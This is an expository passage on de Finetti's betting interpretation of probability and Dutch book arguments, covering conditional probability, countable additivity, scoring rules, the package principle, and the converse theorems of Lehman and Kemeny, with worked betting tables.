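The 1931 paper leaves out conditional probability, which de Finetti considered more delicate than people usually thought. He could have defined the probability of *E*′ given *E*″ as the probability of both divided by the probability of *E*″, as Andrei Kolmogorov did in 1933 in the axiom system that most mathematicians now use. De Finetti objected that this would make the product law true only by definition. He promised a definition with psychological meaning, from which the law would follow. In 1937 he defined conditional probability as Ramsey had, as the person's price for a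 bet on *E*′ that is called off if *E*″ does not occur.

Suppose *E*″ is "the team reaches the final" and *E*′ is "the team wins the final", so that *E*′ implies *E*″. Let *p*″ and *p*′ be their prices, and *p* the price of the called-off bet. There are three cases (the team wins the final, loses it or does not reach it), and the opponent chooses three stakes. The determinant of the three equations is *p*′ − *p* × *p*″. Coherence therefore requires *p*′ = *p* × *p*″, which is the product law.

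Now suppose the person prices *E*″ at 0.5, *E*′ given *E*″ at 0.6, and *E*′ at 0.4, when the product law requires 0.3. The opponent arranges three transactions, which have these results for the person:

| Transaction | Wins the final | Loses the final | Does not reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a 100 bet on *E*′ for 40 | +60 | −40 | −40 |
| Sell a 100 called-off bet on *E*′ for 60 | −40 | +60 | 0 |
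| Sell a 60 bet on *E*″ for 30 | −30 | −30 | +30 |
| Total | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The last bet pays 60 because that is the price of the called-off bet. Someone who buys a 60 bet on *E*″ for 30 will have exactly enough to buy the called-off bet if the team reaches the final. Buying the two bets together therefore amounts to buying a 100 bet on *E*′ for 30. In the table, the person sells this combination for 30 and buys the plain bet for 40, although the two are worth the same.

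If *E*′ does not imply *E*″, the same proof works with "*E*′ and *E*″" in place of *E*′. Gillies prefers this treatment to Kolmogorov's because he thinks it is better to state a substantial assumption openly or prove it than to put it into a definition.

### What coherence leaves open

In the contest with the two Italians, coherence requires only that the price of an Italian victory be the sum of the prices for A and B, with all three between 0 and 1. Infinitely many sets of prices meet this condition, and de Finetti called them all equally legitimate in themselves. He believed that objective probability never exists. He used mathematics to identify the coherent opinions and left the choice among them to practice, good sense and each person's own judgement. He thought this covered most everyday reasoning, such as that of a police inspector with three suspects, who adds up their probabilities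 to judge whether the investigation is on the right track.

Hájek and others complain that such a theory permits opinions we would normally call crazy. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, replies that de Finetti also required people to reason rigorously from all the information they have, and that coherence was only a minor part of what he asked of them. Berkovitz relies mainly on de Finetti's later books. In 1931 de Finetti wrote more bluntly that for a subjectivist the choice is free and arbitrary, so the critics' reading is closer to what he wrote in this period. On either view, the Dutch book argument alone does not determine which suspect the inspector should arrest.

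### Infinitely many events

De Finetti refused to extend the addition law to infinitely many events. In 1931 he remarked that if infinitely many events are incompatible, the probability that one of them occurs must be at least the sum of their probabilities, but may be greater. He had debated the question in 1930 with the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, in five notes published in one volume of the proceedings of the Istituto Lombardo.

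His best-known argument against countable additivity, the addition law for an infinite sequence of events, concerns a lottery with one ticket for every whole number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose a person thinks that every ticket has the same chance. That chance must be 0, because with any positive chance, the total probability of enough tickets would exceed 1. If the chance were one in a million, for example, two million tickets would have a total probability of 2. But if every ticket has chance 0, countable additivity gives a total of 0, although some ticket is certain to win, so anyone who accepts countable additivity must reject the person's opinion. De Finetti found this unreasonable, because the same opinion is permissible for a lottery with any finite number of tickets.

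De Finetti thought that countable additivity had succeeded largely because it was mathematically convenient. Gillies reports that Kolmogorov admitted it was almost impossible to explain the axiom's empirical meaning, and that he adopted it because researchers had found it expedient.

There is nevertheless a Dutch book against de Finetti's lottery player. Someone who prices every ticket at 0 will give away a $1 bet on each number, and an opponent who collects all infinitely many bets is certain to receive $1. Howson notes that, given the other axioms, countable additivity is exactly what rules out such books, provided only a finite sum changes hands. De Finetti's coherence condition permits these prices because it covers only finitely many bets at a time, and any finite set of free tickets leaves other numbers that might win. The betting argument therefore supports countable additivity only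 if we allow infinitely many bets at once. Gillies finds such bets difficult to imagine and sides with de Finetti.

The mathematician Lester Dubins found a more awkward consequence of rejecting the axiom. If a fair coin lands heads, a number *n* is chosen with probability 1/2ⁿ. If it lands tails, the infinite lottery picks the number. Every number has some chance of coming up after heads and none after tails, so the probability of heads given any particular number is 1. The person prices heads at 0.5, but would price it at 1 in a bet called off unless 7 comes up, and likewise for any other number. Howson defends a rule much weaker than countable additivity that blocks this result and also forbids de Finetti's lottery. He leaves open whether to adopt countable additivity itself.

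### Money and honest prices

De Finetti used sums of money as stakes, which Ramsey had avoided. A £500 bet is serious for someone with only £500 in savings, who might refuse to pay £200 for an even chance of winning £500 and also refuse to sell someone else the same chance for £300. No single price would then give the probability. De Finetti therefore kept the stakes small. In his 1964 notes he conceded that his definition "could better, like Ramsey's, deal with expected utilities", meaning the values of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

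Gillies, who prefers stakes in money, thinks a researcher can usually find an amount small enough to do no harm but large enough to make people think. He recalls that de Finetti used to have his students price bets on Italian football matches and invited the porter to join in. The porter knew the most about football and nearly always did best.

A taste for risk or a fear of it may also affect the price. De Finetti agreed that it could affect a single bet, but thought it would not matter to someone who had to accept any bet on either side. If this person thinks ten outcomes equally probable and prices them equally, coherence forces each price to be 1/10. This shows what a coherent person's prices must be, but not that a nervous person's actual prices measure confidence, since those prices may not be coherent.

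De Finetti's other answer was to do without money. In 1931 he proposed four axioms for the relation "at least as probable as":

- Of any two events, one is at least as probable as the other.
- A certain event is more probable than an uncertain one, which is more probable than an impossible one.
- If *A* is at least as probable as *B*, and *B* as *C*, then *A* is at least as probable as *C*.
- If *A* is incompatible with both *B* and *C*, then "*A* or *B*" is at least as probable as "*A* or *C*" exactly when *B* is at least as probable as *C*.

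The argument depends mostly on the last axiom, which de Finetti illustrated with the football championship. Someone who thinks Roma more likely to win than Ambrosiana, and Lazio more likely than Milan, must think a Roman champion more likely than a Milanese one, because "Roma or Lazio" is more probable than "Ambrosiana or Lazio", which is more probable than "Ambrosiana or Milan".

He used an urn to get numbers from these comparisons. If a person thinks each of its *n* balls is equally likely to be drawn, and *m* are white, then drawing a white ball has probability *m*/*n* for that person. Comparing any other event with draws from enough such urns fixes its probability as closely as one likes.

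Even the ordinary addition law is partly a convention on this approach. We could relabel each probability *x* as 2ˣ − 1, which leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and turns 0.5 into 0.414. Two values *a* and *b* on the new scale would then combine as *a* + *b* + *ab* instead of *a* + *b*, so 0.414 and 0.414 would combine to 1. For de Finetti, the real content of the law was that the probability that one of two incompatible events occurs is determined by their individual probabilities and rises when either of those probabilities rises.

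De Finetti defended the fourth axiom by asking what sacrifices a person would make to enjoy some advantage if an event occurred. Someone who has already given up something to have the advantage if *A* occurs will give up a further amount to have it if *B* occurs as well, and at least as much to have it if *C* occurs instead of *B*, provided *C* is no less probable than *B*. This argument avoids money, but it assumes that already having a claim on *A* does not affect how the person compares *B* with *C*. De Finetti said he had deliberately left these arguments vague because the psychology they describe is vague too. In 1937 he presented axioms of this kind before the bets and observed, in a passage Berkovitz quotes, that money is "foreign to the question of probability".

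People like to buy low and sell high, so the opponent must not reveal in advance whether *S* will be positive or negative. But the person may guess the sign. For example, someone who expects the opponent to bet on the home team can profit by setting the price of that bet above their real degree of belief.

This worry eventually led de Finetti to give up betting as a method of measurement. In *The Role of 'Dutch Books' and of 'Proper Scoring Rules'* (1981), he wrote that betting, strictly speaking, belongs to "the Theory of Games". He preferred scoring rules, which need no opponent. Under the Brier rule, a person announces a number *p* and pays a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if the event occurs and *p*² if it does not. Someone who is 70 per cent confident expects a penalty of 0.21 after announcing 0.7, but 0.22 after announcing 0.8. Announcing one's actual degree of confidence always gives the lowest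 expected penalty. This solves the problem of shaded prices, but the problem of value remains, because the penalties still have to be in money or something else the person cares about.

De Finetti proved that the two methods give equivalent definitions of coherence: an opponent can exploit a set of prices exactly when some other set would bring a lower penalty in every case. For example, credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain receive a total penalty of 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it does not. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4, which sum to 1, receive lower penalties of 0.32 and 0.72.

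### Definition or measurement

Philosophers usually take de Finetti to have defined probability as betting behaviour, but Berkovitz thinks he used bets to measure it. De Finetti acknowledged the influence of the physicist Percy Bridgman, who taught that a concept should be defined by the operations used to measure it, and "La prévision" lists Bridgman's book in its bibliography. But de Finetti later explained that by an "operational definition" he meant one "based on a criterion which allows us to measure it". Berkovitz argues that if bets defined probability, it would make no sense to worry that they might misrepresent a person's opinion. De Finetti's change from bets to scoring rules would also have changed the definition, and he never described it that way.

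The early work supports Berkovitz more than one might expect. De Finetti called *p* the probability "by definition" in 1931, but he immediately discussed whether love of risk might distort it, which presupposes that there is something to distort. He also compared the betting price to a thermometer reading. One can define temperature by which of two bodies gives up heat to the other, but a thermometer directly gives a number for a single body, as a bet does for a single event.

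Berkovitz thinks de Finetti treated probability as an instrument for managing uncertainty. This fits Suppes's judgement, in *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought*, that de Finetti held to a strong form of pragmatism throughout his life. It also explains why de Finetti assigned probabilities only to events that someone could in principle verify, a restriction that the usual reading ignores. Nobody can settle a bet on an event that cannot be checked, so incoherent prices for such events would never lose anyone money.

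## How each broken axiom produces a sure loss, and the converse proved in 1955

De Finetti used a determinant to prove that a Dutch book exists whenever the prices for a partition don't sum to 1, but writing out the bets for each axiom takes only arithmetic. Every bet below has a stake of $100, so a price of 0.3 means $30, and the person will buy or sell at that price.

### The losing bets

Suppose the person's price for an event *A* is −0.1. Selling a $100 bet on *A* at that price means paying the buyer $10 to take it. If *A* does not occur, the person loses $10. If it does, the person also owes the buyer $100 and loses $110 in total.

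A price above 1 also produces a sure loss. At 1.1 the person pays $110 for a ticket that pays at most $100, and loses $10 if *A* occurs and $110 if it does not. Selling a bet on "not *A*" at −0.1 has the same results. Armendt compares such a trade to paying a fallible arsonist instead of an insurer. His usual diagnosis is that the person has given one thing two prices, but that is not obviously true here. He argues instead that a risk of loss with no prospect of gain is not worth paying for, and allows that this idea may involve more than consistency.

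An event that is certain to happen has only one possible outcome. Someone who prices it at 0.9 will sell for $90 a ticket that must pay $100, and so lose $10. Someone who prices it at 1.1 will buy the ticket for $110, collect $100 and also lose $10.

The addition axiom needs three bets. Let *A* and *B* be incompatible, with prices of 0.3 and 0.4, so that "*A* or *B*" should cost 0.7. If the person prices it at 0.6, the opponent sells the person the two separate bets and buys the combined one:

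| Transaction | *A* occurs | *B* occurs | Neither occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a bet on *A* for $30 | +70 | −30 | −30 |
| Buy a bet on *B* for $40 | −40 | +60 | −40 |
| Sell a bet on "*A* or *B*" for $60 | −40 | −40 | +60 |
| Total | −10 | −10 | −10 |

If the person prices "*A* or *B*" at 0.8, the directions reverse:

| Transaction | *A* occurs | *B* occurs | Neither occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
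| Sell a bet on *A* for $30 | −70 | +30 | +30 |
| Sell a bet on *B* for $40 | +40 | −60 | +40 |
| Buy a bet on "*A* or *B*" for $80 | +20 | +20 | −80 |
| Total | −10 | −10 | −10 |

In both tables the payouts cancel and only the difference in price remains. With a common stake *S*, the person's loss in every case is

|P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A* or *B*)| × *S*.

Each bet in the two tables looks acceptable to the person. The first gains $70 with probability 0.3 and loses $30 with probability 0.7, which averages out at zero. The opponent does not need to be clever or well informed. Hájek points out that a "bumbling idiot" or a kindly benefactor could sell the person these bets by accident. Inside information would not help to build a Dutch book, which must win in every case, because knowing that *A* will occur only helps someone win in the case where it does.

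### What the bets assume

To guarantee a loss, the opponent has to choose the direction of each bet, because the person who prices "*A* or *B*" at 0.6 must sell that bet and the person who prices it at 0.8 must buy it. The opponent also chooses the stakes, but their size matters much less because, as Armendt notes, the freedom to raise them only makes small losses bigger. An error of 0.001 in the prices costs the person ten cents at a stake of $100 and $1,000 at a stake of $1 million.

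A more substantial assumption is that the person has one price for both buying and selling. Stock-market dealers do not, as Gillies remarks: they quote one price at which they will buy a share and another at which they will sell it. Suppose the person does the same with bets:

| Bet | Will buy at | Will sell at |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | $25 | $35 |
| *B* | $35 | $45 |
| "*A* or *B*" | $55 | $65 |

The midpoints are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, which break the addition axiom as before. But the person now pays $60 for the two separate bets and receives $65 for the combined one, a sure gain of $5. If the bets are reversed, the person receives $80 and pays $55. These three bets produce a sure loss only if the buying prices of *A* and *B* add up to more than the selling price of "*A* or *B*", or if their selling prices add up to less than its buying price. So the argument still rules out some sets of prices,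 but it no longer requires the person to have a single number for each event. Some set of probabilities must only fit between the buying and selling prices, as 0.28, 0.36 and 0.64 do here.

The other two axioms need only one bet each, but the bets against someone who breaks the addition axiom also rely on the package principle. A person who would pay $30 for a bet on *A* and $40 for a bet on *B* may not be willing to pay $70 for both. Schwarz (2018), in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, points out that someone who cares about the net outcome of the three transactions, not about each in isolation, has no evident reason to make them all.

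Hájek describes two ways in which bets can interfere with one another. Two payoffs can be worth far more together than separately, as when each is too small to buy a bus ticket but together they are enough. Placing one bet can also make another worse. He might be confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics, so placing the first bet makes him less likely to win the second. A defender of the argument cannot simply exclude such cases, because a person might break the axioms only about events whose bets interfere, and the argument is supposed to apply to every violation.

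The philosopher Frederic Schick turned this into a charge of circularity in 1986. Armendt, who set out to answer him, lays out the reasoning behind the addition axiom as two equations, where V is the value of a bet to the person:

V(bet on *A*) + V(bet on *B*) = V(both bets together) = V(bet on "*A* or *B*").

The second equation is hard to dispute, because the two bets together pay $100 in exactly the same cases as the single bet. The first is the package principle. Someone could value the separate bets at $30 and $40 but the pair at $60, the same as the bet on "*A* or *B*". This person would be giving the same thing the same price every time, and would refuse to pay $70 for the pair, so the opponent could not complete the book. Anyone who insists that the pair must be worth $70 is assuming that the values of bets add up, when the argument was meant to prove that degrees of belief do.

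In Armendt's example, he has $2. The bus costs $1, and a cab, which he would prefer, costs $6. He would risk $1 to win $6 if a die lands on six, and he would make the same bet on five. He would not make both bets, because losing both would leave him without bus fare and he would have to walk home.

Armendt first replies that the example shows only that dollars are a poor measure of what is at stake. The real prizes are a cab ride and a walk, and the bets should pay in units of value, as Ramsey's do. A critic may answer that people weigh a combined loss more heavily even when they count it in value. Armendt says this critic should already have objected to an earlier assumption. Two bets that can be lost together resemble one bet at double the stake, and measuring belief by a betting quotient assumes that the quotient stays the same when the stake doubles. To defend that assumption, Armendt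 compares a sailor who may drown in a storm with a pedestrian who may need an umbrella. They will take different precautions, but he thinks this is because they have different things to lose, not because the storm seems more likely to one of them. Anyone who denies this is rejecting the whole approach to belief rather than one argument that relies on it.

Armendt admits that the reply has a limit. Fear of combined losses explains why a pair of bets might be worth less than its parts, but not why it might be worth more, as when someone pays extra for one broad insurance policy instead of two narrow ones. The earlier assumptions do not exclude such cases, and he answers only that they would have to be widespread to spoil the bets as an illustration of how belief guides choice. He also does not think that a full theory of value clearly settles the matter, because a persistent critic could find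 the same additivity hidden in its axioms, including Ramsey's. Schick is therefore right that the package principle is an extra premise, which Armendt makes plausible for small bets in units of value but does not prove.

### Why the argument needs a converse

Even with all these assumptions, the losing bets are not yet a reason to obey the axioms, because people whose prices obey them might also be open to a sure loss. Hájek compares the incomplete argument to a warning that people who break a certain rule will eventually die. The warning is true, but it gives no reason to keep the rule, since people who keep it die too. The argument also needs the converse theorem, which says that no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss to someone whose prices obey the axioms.

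The proof takes a few lines. List every possible combination of results for the events in question. These cases form a partition, and by the axioms their probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1. Since the probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the cases in which it occurs, we can calculate a bet's expected gain from its price. For a bet on *E* with stake *S*, it is

P(*E*)(*S* − P(*E*)*S*) − (1 − P(*E*))P(*E*)*S* = 0.

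This holds whether *S* is positive or negative. The expected gain of a finite set of bets is the sum of the expected gains of its members, so it is also zero. As in de Finetti's proof for a partition, this means the set cannot lose money in every case.

For example, let the prices be 0.3 for *A*, 0.4 for *B* and 0.7 for "*A* or *B*". The opponent sells the person a $100 bet on *A* and a $50 bet on "*A* or *B*", and buys a $200 bet on *B*. The person gains $165 if *A* occurs, loses $135 if *B* occurs and gains $15 if neither does. The expected gain is 0.3 × 165 − 0.4 × 135 + 0.3 × 15 = 0. It would also be zero with any other stakes.

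"Obeying the axioms" needs a careful definition when someone has priced only a few events. Suppose exactly one of *A*, *B* and *C* must occur, and a person prices "*A* or *B*", "*B* or *C*" and "*A* or *C*" at 0.5 each. No two of these events are incompatible, so the addition axiom does not apply to them directly. But exactly two of the three bets will pay, so a person who sells all three as $100 bets takes in $150 and pays out $200. *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events* (Flaminio, 2021) gives the modern statement of de Finetti's theorem, which covers this case: prices for finitely many events are coherent exactly when they can be extended to a probability for all the events under consideration. The three prices of 0.5 cannot, because the probabilities of *A*, *B* and *C* would then add up to 0.75 rather than 1.

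The second detail is which events count as certain. If the second axiom covers only the truths of elementary logic, a person can obey it and still bet against "nothing is both red and green all over", a bet that loses whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Dutch book arguments concludes that the axiom and the notion of a sure loss have to match. In the proof above, they match if the list contains exactly the cases that count as possible.

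### Lehman, Kemeny and Shimony

In 1955 Lehman described his first theorem as essentially contained in de Finetti's work and claimed only his third and fourth as new. He wanted to treat the subject more precisely and to connect it with the theory of confirmation that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap was then developing, which studies how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Lehman therefore assigns prices to pairs of sentences. The price C(*h*, *e*) is the rate at which someone would bet on the hypothesis *h* if they knew the evidence *e*.

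Kemeny also addressed Carnap's theory, which critics had faulted for applying the axioms of probability to degrees of confirmation without justifying them. The axioms make obvious sense for frequencies, since if no day is both wet and snowy, the share of days that are one or the other is the sum of the two shares, but a degree of confirmation is not a frequency. In *Fair bets and inductive probabilities*, Kemeny (1955) proved that the axioms are necessary and sufficient for degrees of confirmation to be fair betting quotients. He had presented most of the paper at a conference in New York in May 1953 and learned of Lehman's result only afterwards. Together, Kemeny and Lehman extended de Finetti's theorem from one person's opinions to a general theory of evidence. The betting argument thus came to support Carnap's project, although that project was closer in spirit to Keynes's logical relations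 than to Ramsey's attack on them.

Kemeny also settled what would be required to meet a stricter standard, which Abner Shimony had proposed in work published the same year. Under Shimony's definition, quoted in *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968), a person's betting rates fail if some choice of stakes means that the person "can at best lose nothing" and in at least one possible case loses something. Shimony called his condition coherence and Kemeny called it strict fairness, but it is now usually called strict coherence.

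Suppose someone is so sure of an ordinary event, such as a train running tomorrow, that they give it probability 1. They will pay $100 for a ticket that pays $100 if the train runs, so they break even if it runs and lose $100 if it doesn't. De Finetti's condition permits this bet because the loss is not certain, but Shimony's forbids it. Kemeny showed that one additional axiom, which he called highly controversial, is exactly what Shimony's condition requires. In effect, the axiom allows probability 1 only for what the evidence logically guarantees.

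Hájek calls such a set of bets a "semi-Dutch Book" and doubts that it reveals any inconsistency. The person, who is 100 per cent confident that the train will run, can admit that it is logically possible that it will not and still not be troubled by the bet. Someone facing a real Dutch book cannot give that answer, because they lose whether or not what they expect happens. The player in de Finetti's infinite lottery also violates strict coherence, by giving every ticket a probability of 0 although any of them might win.

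### Sure gains

The converse theorem does not answer Hájek's argument from sure gains, the "Czech book". If someone who prices *A*, *B* and "*A* or *B*" at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 sells the first two bets and buys the third, they take in $70, pay $60 and keep $10 whatever happens. Hájek observes that sure gains and sure losses are completely symmetrical. Prices that break the axioms allow both, and prices that obey them allow neither, because an expected gain of zero rules out both winning in every case and losing in every case.

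He repairs the argument by counting favourable bets as acceptable along with fair ones, since someone who would pay $30 for a bet would surely pay $20 for it. People who break the axioms still accept the bets in the tables above, so they can still suffer a sure loss. Obeying the axioms still prevents a sure loss, because every bet a person accepts then has an expected gain of zero or more.

Sure gains, however, are now open to everyone. A person with prices of 0.3 for *A* and 0.7 for "not *A*" obeys the axioms, and would gladly buy the two bets for $20 and $60. Together they cost $80, and exactly one of them pays $100. But only people who break the axioms are exposed to a sure loss. The repair assumes that people find every fair or favourable bet acceptable, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry denies is true in general. Someone may reasonably turn down a favourable bet because of other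 bets they already hold, so the repaired argument needs the package principle as much as the original did.
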